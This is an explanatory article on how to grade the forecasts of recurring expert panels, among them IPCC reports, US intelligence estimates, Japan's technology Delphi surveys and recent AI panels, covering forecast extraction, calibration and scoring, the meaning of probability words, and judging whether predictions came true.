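# Grading recurring expert panel reports on technology against what later happened

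## What recurring expert panels predict and what it means to grade them

Governments and international bodies regularly ask groups of experts where a technology or a risk is heading. Many of these groups report repeatedly under the same mandate. Climate scientists publish a new assessment every few years, intelligence agencies write estimates about foreign countries, and Japanese researchers answer a survey on future technology every five years. A group of this kind is a panel, and each edition of its work is a round. Grading a panel means finding the statements about the future in its old rounds and checking them against what later happened.

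A forecast about Yugoslavia illustrates what grading involves. On 18 October 1990, the US intelligence agencies jointly predicted that the country would "cease to function as a federal state within one year" and would "probably dissolve within two". Slovenia and Croatia declared independence eight months later, on 25 June 1991, and by January 1992 the Yugoslav state no longer existed, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992*.

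That forecast looks clearly correct, but a grader also has to consider the others in the same document. The agencies called a full-scale war between the republics unlikely, and the war that followed in Croatia killed tens of thousands of people. It is arguable whether that was a war "between the republics", since Croatia fought its own Serb minority and a federal army that sided with them. Treverton and Miles (2015), in *Unheeded Warning of War*, a study for the CIA's in-house research centre, list two errors: the agencies expected fighting in Kosovo that did not break out, and they misjudged how fast the country would slide into civil war. The agencies also wrote "will" about the first year and "probably" about the second, so a grader has to decide what probability each word stands for. It is also unclear how difficult the forecast was. Several officials said afterwards that they had learned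 nothing new from the estimate, but earlier in 1990 the French and British governments had dismissed American warnings about the same country.

The grader works in a fixed order, first extracting the forecasts from the text and noting the date, probability and any conditions attached to each. The grader then judges whether each predicted event happened, preferably using a rule written beforehand. A forecast whose outcome is on record is called a resolved forecast. Next, the grader calculates a score for the resolved forecasts and compares it with the score a much simpler method would have earned on the same questions. The grader repeats these steps for the next round, because one round cannot show whether a panel is improving.

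### The panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose scientists review what is known about the climate, published its first report in 1990. The IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* explains that policymakers wanted clear guidance, so the panel asked its authors for best estimates wherever possible and an assessment of the uncertainties. Most of the resulting predictions are quantities, such as degrees of warming or centimetres of sea level rise, and most depend on an assumed path of emissions.

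A national intelligence estimate is also a written consensus. An analyst from one agency, often the CIA, usually drafts it, and representatives of all the contributing agencies review it line by line. An agency that disagrees can add a dissenting footnote, though the Yugoslavia estimate had none. Estimates return to the same subjects more than they follow a regular schedule. Treverton and Miles count 34 estimative reports on Yugoslavia between 1948 and 1990, so the estimates on a single country can form a long record.

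Japan has run technology surveys since 1971, each covering about the next thirty years. Yokoo (2011), writing from the institute responsible for the surveys, describes their Delphi method in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*. Organisers send experts a questionnaire asking, for example, when a given technology will arrive. They then send it again with a summary of everyone's answers and invite the experts to reconsider. Some move towards the majority view, which narrows the spread of answers. The panel's forecast is the median year, the one that splits the answers in half. The 1992 survey covered 1,149 topics and drew 2,385 responses. Yokoo acknowledges that a median can hide the views of a minority who correctly foresaw a development.

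Panels on artificial intelligence are newer and come in both forms. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 scientists and experts, released a preliminary written report in July 2026, with a full one due in 2027. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses surveys. In each wave, it asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) for numerical forecasts on specific questions.

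### Five kinds of statement

Predictions are easiest to grade when they take the form of a probability attached to an event. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. If that happens, an expert who said 95% deserves more credit than the median expert, and one who said 20% deserves less. But a single outcome can't show whether 60% was the right probability. Grading probabilities requires a scoring rule and many resolved forecasts.

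Panels often express probabilities in words instead of numbers. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) describes a forecast by analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit that it was "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. The analysts had an agreed value of one in ten for that phrase. Most verbal probabilities have no agreed value, so the grader has to assign one when extracting the forecast.

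Other statements give a range for a quantity. In 1990, the IPCC's scientists expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. When researchers checked the prediction at its halfway point, the Scottish newspaper The Herald reported an expected rise by 2010 of 0.35 to 0.75°C and an actual rise of 0.35 or 0.39°C, depending on the method. The lower figure is exactly at the bottom of the range. Judges therefore need to agree, during judging, on how to measure the outcome. The score must also account for the range's width, since a forecast of zero to five degrees would have been safe but worthless.

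A date is a forecast of when something will happen. Japanese experts answering the 1997 survey expected livestock to be cloned from a somatic cell (an ordinary body cell) in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts answered. That error is easy to measure, at about eighteen years. Grading a date is usually harder because the event has not happened yet or has only partly happened, so the result depends heavily on how the event is judged. In a LEAP wave that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks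 from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because the question was about first release and the models were already out. Under slightly looser wording, the event would have happened within a week of the survey closing.

A conditional projection states what will happen if certain assumptions hold. In 1990 the IPCC projected that, if emissions followed a path it called Business-as-Usual, the world in 2025 would be about 1°C warmer than in 1990, or about 2°C warmer than before industrialization. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts the observed figure at 1.39°C, well below 2°C. Part of the gap comes from the starting point. The 2°C figure implied about a degree of warming by 1990, but the panel's own estimate of the rise over the previous hundred years was only 0.3 to 0.6°C. The emissions assumption also failed to hold, since greenhouse gases rose more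 slowly than on the Business-as-Usual path, as the climate website Skeptical Science points out. A grader has to redo the projection with actual emissions before scoring the scientists' understanding of the climate.

Finally, some warnings come without a probability. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, said at the release of its preliminary report that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it grows more capable, in a statement published by the United Nations (2026). The warning may be important, but it has no date and no threshold for "catastrophic", so it would be equally consistent with a disaster or with fifty years without one. LEAP asked experts about a similar worry with a deadline and thresholds, and the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end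 of 2050. When extracting predictions from a report, the grader has to decide how to handle the vaguer kind of warning. The grader can ask several readers what probability they take it to imply, or can set it aside as ungradable and report how much of the document was set aside for the same reason.

### Calibration, discrimination, baseline and horizon

Suppose three neighbours each announce a chance of rain every morning for 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. Anna says 30% every day. Bruno says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of those. He says 10% on the other 60 days, and it rains on six. Clara says 40% on every day that turns out wet and 20% on every day that turns out dry.

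Anna is perfectly calibrated, meaning that her probabilities match how often the event happens. It rains on 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella, because she lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Bruno is calibrated and has a fair amount of discrimination. Clara discriminates perfectly but is underconfident, meaning that she is far too cautious in her probabilities. It always rains when she says 40%. Overconfidence is the opposite fault, as when someone says 95% and is right only 70% of the time.

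Clara's fault is easier to correct than Anna's. A neighbour who has kept a record of Clara's forecasts and the weather can read her 40% as "rain", but no adjustment can extract information from Anna's forecasts. Mandel and Barnes found a milder case of Clara's problem in the Canadian forecasts, and improved the calibration afterwards by using a fixed rule to move the analysts' probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

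Anna is still useful as a baseline, which is a simple forecast that any expert ought to beat. "The same weather as yesterday" is another. Without a baseline, a grader cannot tell whether the forecaster is skilled or the subject is easy to predict. Anyone who says "no rain" every morning in a desert will look highly skilled, and so will anyone who says "no war in the next six months" about most pairs of countries.

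The remaining term is horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. Forecasting rain tomorrow is a different problem from forecasting rain three weeks from now, so a fair comparison between panels has to separate short horizons from long ones. Over short spans, a longer horizon does not always make forecasts visibly worse. Mandel and Barnes compared forecasts looking up to six months ahead with forecasts looking from six months to about a year ahead, and discrimination was no worse for the longer ones. That result offers little reassurance about a survey that looks thirty years ahead. Long horizons also delay grading, as with the IPCC's projection for 2025, which was made 35 years before that date.

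### Accuracy, usefulness and famous cases

The Yugoslavia estimate was right, but it had "almost no impact on US policy", according to Thomas Shreeve, who studied it for the National Defense University. Treverton and Miles interviewed policymakers to find out why. Iraq had just invaded Kuwait, the Soviet Union was collapsing, and senior officials had little attention to spare. Some of them knew Yugoslavia well, and may have been more reluctant for that reason to hear that it would not survive. The agencies also offered no options. One official had wanted "some course of action the consequences of which would not be horrible". Marten van Heuven, the intelligence officer who commissioned the estimate, thought this complaint unfair because the estimate was not meant to judge policy, and the agencies would probably not have agreed unanimously if it had. A better accuracy score would not settle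 whether the estimate should have included policy options.

A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. If governments cut emissions because a projection alarmed them, the projected warming does not occur, and a careless grader marks the scientists down even though their warning worked. Skeptical Science mentions steps such as the Kyoto Protocol as one possible reason why greenhouse gases grew more slowly than the 1990 path; the other is that the path was too pessimistic from the start. A panel can also protect its record by sticking to safe forecasts, so it helps to know how difficult each forecast was and how much it mattered to policy. Mandel and Barnes got this information from expert coders.

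A single famous success or failure is poor evidence of how good a panel is. The first draft of the Yugoslavia estimate concluded that the Yugoslavs would muddle through because they would not let the country collapse. Van Heuven and his colleagues were not persuaded, and he assigned another drafter. Had he kept the first version, the same agencies with the same information would have produced a notorious failure. Misses can also mislead, because a panel that gives 80% to many events should see one in five of them fail to happen. If none ever does, its probabilities are too low. Overconfidence and underconfidence show up only across many forecasts, and Mandel and Barnes argue that reviews of single cases are likely to overlook them. Such reviews can also do harm if an agency blamed for missing a threat starts raising too many alarms, then raises too few after it is blamed for those.

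### Who keeps score

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, observe that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts, and so do not know how good the forecasts are or which way they err. Mandel and Barnes give several reasons. Analysts seldom use numbers, and many resist using them. Their organisations do not routinely record outcomes. Clear guidance on how to measure such judgements is recent, and some people in the field may worry about what a scorecard would reveal. In the magazine Policy Options, Mandel adds that tracking accuracy takes time, and that intelligence agencies hold analysts to account mainly for following good procedure, not for how their forecasts turn out.

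Some other panels do review their past forecasts. Since its fifth survey, Japan has had experts assess what became of the topics in earlier ones, and by the 2009 check about 70% of those in the first five had been at least partly realised. In its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC plotted its 1990 regional temperature projections against observations. The Canadian intelligence unit is unusual among intelligence organisations in having graded its forecasts. Its scorecard began with Alan Barnes, who directed the analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. He routinely had them record a numerical probability for each probability word they used, and he tracked the outcomes. The numbers never appeared in the finished reports but were still on file when Mandel offered to do the statistics, so the two men could grade 1,514 forecasts from about six years of ordinary work.

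## Turning a report's text into forecasts that can be graded

A report makes many separate claims, so it cannot be right or wrong as a whole. *Assessing estimative accuracy* argues for grading individual statements, using the 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran as an example. The estimate's key judgments covered when Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme, whether it had restarted the programme and how much fissile material it had imported. All three concern the past or present, so a grader looking for forecasts would leave them out.

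### Extracting the forecasts

A grader can use a whole report, only its summary, or a random sample of pages, but has to choose before checking any outcomes. A grader who already knows the outcomes may be tempted to add a chapter that turned out well or drop one that turned out badly. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) graded fourteen documents about politics and security: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two estimates from the US intelligence agencies. For the two US estimates, they used only the declassified key judgments. Long reports often state the same forecast in both the summary and a chapter, and the grader should count it once.

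The next step is to find every statement about the future and split those that contain more than one forecast. The 2007 US estimate on Iraq stated that the involvement of outside countries was "not likely to be a major driver of violence" or of the prospects for stability. Lehner and colleagues recorded one forecast about violence and another about stability. A judge later rated the first wrong and the second right, so nobody could have given the original sentence a single grade. Forecasts from the same sentence are often right or wrong together, so 100 forecasts from 50 sentences provide less evidence than 100 unrelated forecasts.

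For each forecast, the coder writes down the event, the date or period, any condition, and the words that express certainty, such as "probably" or "we expect". Any missing detail the grader has to supply should go in a separate column. Some of the fourteen documents gave no clear period, so Lehner and colleagues added one, such as January 2007 to July 2009 for the Iraq estimate. Otherwise they stayed close to the original wording, even when it would obviously be hard to grade. In its forecast for 2006, Stratfor wrote that the Iranian nuclear crisis would likely result in Tehran "eventually backing down". If the two sides negotiated a settlement, each could claim that the other had backed down. A grader could change the event to "Iran stops enriching uranium", which is easy to judge, but the forecast would then be the grader's rather than Stratfor's. People who write such documents defended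 their vagueness to the researchers because they felt that strict wording would stop them saying what they meant. "Backing down" does capture something important, which is that a government accepts an outcome it did not want.

Lehner and colleagues excluded conditional forecasts. Doing the same with IPCC reports would remove most of their projections, so graders of such reports should record each forecast's condition and group the conditional forecasts separately.

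Two coders (two people, or a person and a language model) should do all this independently and then compare their results. Percentage agreement overstates how consistently they identify forecasts, because most sentences in a report are obviously not forecasts. Suppose two coders read 200 sentences and each marks 40 as forecasts, but only 30 of those are the same. They agree on 180 of the 200 sentences, or 90%. If each had marked 40 sentences at random, they would have agreed on about 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance, which here is 22 points out of 32, or 0.69. The overlap is also worth reporting, since both coders marked only 30 of the 50 sentences that at least one of them marked. The coders can then settle their disagreements by discussion, but they should keep their original answers on file.

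Finally, the grader counts the statements that dropped out and notes why. Lehner and colleagues extracted 237 forecasts, not including conditional ones, and settled the outcomes of 187, losing 50 (21%). A reader who saw only the score for the 187 would not know how much of the original text it covered.

### The trouble with grading only clear or famous statements

The statements that graders drop as too vague are unlikely to be a random sample. Experts can be most precise about things they already measure, and those may also be the easiest things to predict. For example, a panel might give an 80% chance to each of 100 events. Sixty of the forecasts are precise statements about trends, and 54 of them come true. The other 40 are vaguer statements about political decisions, and 20 of them come true. The panel was right 74 times out of 100, so its 80% was slightly too high. A grader who keeps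 only the precise statements finds that 54 out of 60, or 90%, came true and concludes that the panel was underconfident.

Choosing famous forecasts is worse, because the outcome often made them famous. Suppose a panel gives each of 50 possible crises a 10% chance and five happen, which is perfect calibration. Newspapers will write about the five crises the panel thought very unlikely, and hardly anyone will remember the other 45. A grader who collects forecasts from press coverage will find five events that were given a 10% chance, all of which happened.

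A grader who has to drop some statements can check the result by recalculating the score with each of them counted as a 50% forecast. A 50% forecast gets the same penalty whether or not the event happens, so the grader doesn't need to know the outcome. If the panel still scores well, dropping the statements probably didn't hide a bad record.

Authors also select which forecasts to include before anyone grades them. In the fourteen documents, 61% of the graded forecasts had probabilities between 70% and 90%. Lehner and colleagues think that authors writing short documents for policymakers leave out what is obvious and prefer to describe what will happen rather than what won't. They compare this to asking someone to forecast 100 events and then revealing only ten of the forecasts, all close to 75%. Those ten will show almost no discrimination, however good the forecaster is. This selection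 affects calibration less, so the researchers give calibration more weight. A panel that wants to demonstrate discrimination has to publish forecasts of unlikely events too.

### Official scales for probability words

Before Cuban exiles made their failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave them about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. Their written advice to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote it meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018).

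Some organisations now publish a table of what their probability words mean. The IPCC scale below is for its 2007 report, as reproduced in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009). The US scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the official writing standard for American intelligence analysts.

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
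|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The two scales define the same words differently. An American analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", but an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". The IPCC's categories also overlap, because anything over 90% is both "likely" and "very likely". An author who thought the chance was 95% would presumably have written "very likely", so a grader may prefer to read "likely" as 66% to 90%, which lowers the midpoint of the range from 83% to 78%.

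Any such scale also loses information. Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions in world politics, and rounded them into broader categories like those analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, including with the seven categories of the US scale. A grader who has only the experts' words will therefore tend to score them lower than their own numbers would have.

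### Can anyone score "medium confidence"?

The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". The current system dates from a meeting in July 2010 that produced Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). According to *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*, a summary by the Swiss academies of sciences (SCNAT), confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Confidence is different from probability. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a fair coin. Most people would say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads.

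A statement such as "crop losses will increase (medium confidence)" contains a forecast and a comment on the evidence, but no probability. A grader can check whether crop losses increased, but can't penalize the panel for being too sure or not sure enough. Treating "medium" as 50% would be a mistake, because the panel may think an increase is very probable even though the studies behind it are few or inconsistent.

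Older IPCC reports need a different rule because the guidance for the 2007 report attached odds to the confidence levels. "Medium" meant about five chances in ten, so a grader can score those statements. In that report, the physical science working group mostly used likelihood, while the impacts group used a mixture of likelihood and confidence, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010). The 2010 guidance made confidence a qualitative measure, according to Jebeile and Drouet's *Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC* (2014).

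Graders can use confidence levels without turning them into numbers, by recording the level beside each forecast and checking whether "high confidence" forecasts come true more often than "medium confidence" ones. If they don't, the labels don't help readers decide which forecasts to trust.

Intelligence assessments can also be hard to grade because they give a level of confidence instead of a probability. The 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election included a guide to fourteen probability terms, but its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues suppose that the CIA and FBI also thought the claim more probable than the NSA did. That seems reasonable, but a grader still can't tell whether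 "moderate" meant 60% or 85%.

### How readers understand the IPCC's words

A report's writers may follow a scale for words like "likely" that their readers have never seen. Budescu and colleagues tested this with 223 people from the University of Illinois community, about 60% of them students. Participants read thirteen sentences from the 2007 IPCC report, four of which the researchers had altered so that "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared as often as "likely" and "very likely". Only five of the thirteen were about the future, since the IPCC also uses these words for claims about ancient sea levels or the causes of past warming. For each sentence, participants moved a slider to show the probability they thought the writers intended, and gave the lowest and highest values that would fit.

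One group saw only the sentences. Another could open the IPCC's table at any time by clicking a button. Two more groups saw a numerical range printed beside every probability word. One of these groups saw the official range, and the other saw a narrower one.

Among people who did not see numbers in the text, the median reading of "very likely", which officially means over 90%, was 86%. The median reading of "very unlikely", which officially means under 10%, was 33%. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Being able to open the table of official meanings helped only a little. Printing numbers beside the words helped more, moving the median for "very likely" to 90% and for "very unlikely" to 17%. It also reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Participants' age, sex and views on climate change did not consistently explain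 the differences between them.

A much larger study found the same pattern elsewhere. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes 25 samples of readers in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses to eight IPCC sentences. In every sample, people read the probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma, covering the study for the news site SciDev.Net, write that 27% of readers understood the words as the IPCC meant them, and 40% did when they also saw numbers. The average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%, according to *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014). Language and culture also matter. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers did.

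Budescu recommends always printing numbers beside the words, removing the overlaps and moving the boundaries closer to ordinary usage. He and his colleagues based new boundaries on American readers' answers and tested them on British and Australian readers. About 40% of the latter's estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. New boundaries would help readers but complicate grading across rounds, because "likely" would change meaning from one report to the next. A panel that changes its scale should keep publishing the old one alongside its old reports.

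These experiments show that a forecast can have two probabilities, the one the authors meant and the one readers understood. Suppose an IPCC report calls twenty events "very likely" and nineteen of them happen. The scientists were well calibrated by their own scale, but readers who thought "very likely" meant 70% received a forecast that was much too cautious.

### Three ways to assign a number

The simplest method replaces each probability word with the midpoint of its range in a fixed table. This takes little work, and anyone can repeat it. If the table was chosen beforehand, a grader also has little room to adjust the numbers after seeing the results. But the method works only if the report's authors used the same table, and it can't deal with phrases such as "fair chance" or "could". The Canadian intelligence unit avoided the problem by having analysts record their own number for each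 word as they wrote.

Panels that did not do this cannot easily make up for it later by asking their members what they meant. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that Tetlock, a psychologist who studied political experts, found that the experts' memories of the probabilities they had given drifted by 10 to 15 percentage points towards what had happened. They suspect that something similar happens with vague words. An analyst who wrote that an event "may occur" could honestly remember having thought it probable if it happened, and improbable if it did not.

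The MITRE researchers asked independent readers instead. They gave each document and its list of forecasts to at least three people, who estimated the probability that the text implied, regardless of their own views, and then averaged the estimates. For the forecast that outside countries would not be a major driver of violence in Iraq, five readers gave 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 85%, for an average of 79%. Readers disagreed more about Turkey, which the estimate described as "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied probability that Turkey would succeed at 30%, 50% and 70%. Lehner and colleagues treat such wide disagreement as evidence that a statement is largely meaningless as a forecast.

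Three people read all fourteen documents and agreed fairly well overall. Their answers had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%. A gap that wide could change whether a panel looks overconfident, so a grader should use more than one reader and publish each reader's answers.

Readers may also know what happened, since most of the documents were several years old. To test whether this inflated the scores, Lehner and colleagues included three forecasts for 2011 and had readers infer the probabilities early that year. Calibration was about the same as for the older documents and discrimination was better, so there was no sign of inflation. But this is a weak test because the documents were different, and a few easy forecasts could have hidden a modest hindsight effect. Of the 23 events in the 2011 group that did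 not happen, 14 came from the Sudan forecast, and readers had given those 14 an average probability of less than 8%.

The readers' own opinions are harder to keep out. For the 2011 documents, readers gave their personal forecasts only after inferring the authors' probabilities. In a later study of a US intelligence prediction market, five analysts gave their own forecasts first, as Mandel notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019). That order seems riskier, because someone who has just committed to 80% may tend to find 80% in the text. Budescu told SciDev.Net that his participants' answers may also have been influenced by their own views of the events.

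Another approach is to keep the whole range and calculate the score at both ends. A common penalty for a forecast is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the IPCC calls ten events "likely" and seven of them happen. The average penalty is 0.21 if "likely" means 66% and 0.30 if it means 100%. A simpler method with a penalty of 0.35 would score worse than the panel at both ends and at every value in between, so the exact meaning of "likely" would not change which did better.

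The grader has to use the same value for all ten forecasts. Choosing the most flattering end of the range for each one after seeing the outcome would reduce the penalty to 0.13, and choosing the harshest would raise it to 0.38. Analysts who remember their vague forecasts generously are, in effect, choosing the most flattering end.

If a panel published a scale and followed it, the main score should use the midpoints of that scale's ranges, because the panel chose those meanings itself. Calculating the score at both ends of each range shows how much the result depends on using midpoints. Independent readers' interpretations are better when the panel had no scale, or when the aim is to learn how the audience understood the report.

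### A worked example from the UN's report on AI

The preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released in July has no scale for probability or confidence. It often uses words such as "likely" and "may" but never defines them. One of its clearest statements about the future concerns AI agents, which can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The panel cites a study of certain software tasks, which found that the length of the longest tasks the best AI systems could finish doubled every four to seven months. "If this rate of improvement continues," the panel writes, "AI agents will soon complete tasks" that now take human programmers days or weeks.

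To grade that sentence, someone has to add a good deal to it. This is one possible version:

| Element | The panel's wording | A version someone could grade |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "AI agents" | At least one agent available to the public |
| Event | "complete tasks" | Completes at least half of a fixed set of software tasks without human help |
| Task length | "days or weeks" | 40 working hours for an experienced programmer |
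| Date | "soon" | By 31 December 2027 |
| Condition | "If this rate of improvement continues" | Task length on a named test keeps doubling at least every seven months |
| Certainty | "will" | A stated probability, such as 90% |

Each of these choices could change the result. A one-day task takes about eight working hours and a two-week task about 80. At the rates the panel cites, agents would need 13 to 23 months to progress from one to the other, so two graders could agree on every fact about AI progress and still disagree by more than a year about when the forecast came true. The required success rate also matters. Elsewhere, the panel describes older tests in which agents beat human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. It is unclear whether the panel would count an agent that only sometimes finishes long tasks as "completing"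 them.

The condition is also a problem, because if task length keeps doubling every seven months, agents must eventually reach week-long tasks. The panel gives no probability that the doubling will continue, which is the hard part to predict. Under the MITRE rules, the sentence would not count as a forecast. The panel could have made a more informative forecast by dropping the "if" and giving, say, a 70% chance that agents will complete 40-hour tasks by the end of 2027.

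The grader supplied most of the details in the table, so a miss would not be entirely the panel's fault. It is fairer to write several versions of the forecast in advance, with different deadlines and task lengths, and report the result for each. The panel deserves credit if agents pass under every version. If they pass under only some, the grader should report that the panel's sentence was too vague to settle.

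A grader also has to decide what probability "likely" stands for. In a passage about access to AI, the panel writes that "national security considerations will likely restrict access to the most powerful models". Suppose a grader adds a deadline and a definition of restricted access, and the restrictions do not come in time. If "likely" means 75%, the penalty is 0.75 squared, or 0.56. If it means 90%, the penalty is 0.81. If the restrictions do come in time, the penalty is smaller under the 90% reading, at 0.01 compared with 0.06. Nothing in the report favours either reading. Over many forecasts, reading "likely" as 90% gives the panel a better score only if more than about 82% of its "likely" events happen.

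Other passages contain even less that can be graded. The panel describes possible short-, medium- and long-term paths for AI but gives no dates. The medium term includes "mature interpretability tools", meaning reliable ways to see what is happening inside a model, and the long term includes agents that improve themselves. If those agents appeared before the tools matured, a grader could say that the panel got the order wrong, but not by how many years.

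The most precise forecasts in the report are other people's estimates of AI's economic effects, which the panel quotes. They include the median from a large survey of economists and other experts. A grader should credit or blame the original forecasters for these estimates, and should check the source. The main text gives the survey's median for AI's contribution to total factor productivity (growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) as roughly 1.2% a year by 2030, but a footnote gives the same 1.2% as the growth of total factor productivity itself. Those are very different predictions, so a coder who copied only the main text could grade one that the respondents never made.

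## Deciding whether a prediction came true

Once the forecasts are listed, someone has to decide whether each one came true. Japan's technology surveys are a good practical example because they are the longest-running national series of their kind. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), who traced the topics about artificial intelligence through the series, put its total at twelve surveys and about 10,000 topics by 2025. Each topic is a short statement with a predicted year. In 1992, for example, the experts expected "Development of an HIV vaccine" in 2003.

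### How Japan judged its old surveys

In 2009 the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which runs the surveys, asked twelve expert panels to review the first five, which were published between 1971 and 1992 and contained 4,320 topics in total. The panels rated each topic "fully realized", "partially realized" or "not realized". They reached their ratings by joint discussion (Yokoo 2010, Japanese original). A panel could choose "partially realized" if only part of the topic had come about, or if the whole topic had come about on one interpretation of the wording but not on another. When a topic had failed, the panel also recorded why.

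NISTEP had set up these panels to prepare its ninth survey, so the judges knew the technologies well. They may also have wanted their own fields to look successful. Because they discussed the topics together, there is no record of how often they disagreed at first.

The next assessment, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), which the Institute for Future Engineering carried out for NISTEP, used a longer procedure. It covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey (2001), 384 that appeared only in the sixth (1997), and 147 from the fifth that the 2009 panels had judged unrealised. The assessors first looked for press releases, news articles and similar documents, and gave each topic a provisional rating. They then sent NISTEP's network of experts an online questionnaire about topics they could not settle from the documents. Finally, in meetings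 for each field or in interviews, people with experience of the surveys rated the remaining topics and checked the earlier ratings. The assessors could also answer "unknown", which was not an option in 2009.

The questionnaire dealt mainly with topics that the first stage had marked as unrealised or unclear. Rechecking apparent failures can only raise the success rate, so it would have been better to send the experts a random sample of the apparent successes too. The final check may have caught some topics wrongly marked as realised.

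### What "70% realised" means

Both assessments found that about 70% of topics had come true at least in part. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the second set of topics included 147 known failures and left out the topics from the same survey that had already succeeded.

In the 2009 assessment, topics on the environment, safety, health and life science did well if partial successes count. Information and communications technology had a high share of full successes. Transport and energy did badly on either measure. Topics that the experts had expected to come true soon did so more often than average, and topics they had rated unimportant usually came true less often.

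Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, accounting for more than three-quarters of the failures in medicine and health care. In energy, transport, construction, space and ocean technology, cost was also a major obstacle. In communications, the panels blamed the arrival of a rival technology for about 30% of the failures from the 1987 and 1992 surveys. The experts surveyed in 1992 had expected an international digital telephone network (ISDN) to reach almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary.

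These reasons are judgements too. For one 1987 topic, the experts expected electronic newspapers, broadcast to subscribers by satellite or terrestrial signal, to be in wide use by 2001. The panels put the failure down to low demand. But people did start reading newspapers over the internet, so "rival technology" seems at least as good a reason.

The 70% figure's most important omission is timing. The panels did not compare the predicted year with the actual one, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived. A technology that experts expected in 1985 and that arrived in 2008 therefore counted as a success. The figure is a useful measure of how many of the things the experts were asked about had happened by the time of judging, but it is little evidence of whether they knew when. A judge who can't name a year can usually give a range, from the last year in which the technology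 clearly did not exist to the first year in which it clearly did. That is enough to distinguish an error of two years from an error of twenty.

Some topics also count more than once. The 1971 and 1977 surveys asked about the same nationwide emergency medical network. The 1992 survey listed effective measures against the spread of cancer under two fields, and the experts gave 2007 in one and 2011 in the other.

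### How much "partially realised" covers

The 2009 panels rated 10% of the topics in the 1992 survey as fully realised and 58% as partially realised, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011). The experts' success rate was therefore 10% if only fully realised topics count, or 68% if partially realised ones count too. The institute says that topics about the wide adoption of a technology are especially hard to judge, because adoption depends on social conditions, and that many of them are rated "partial". In the 2022 assessment, the official meaning of "partial" included topics that were unclearly defined but had come about to some extent.

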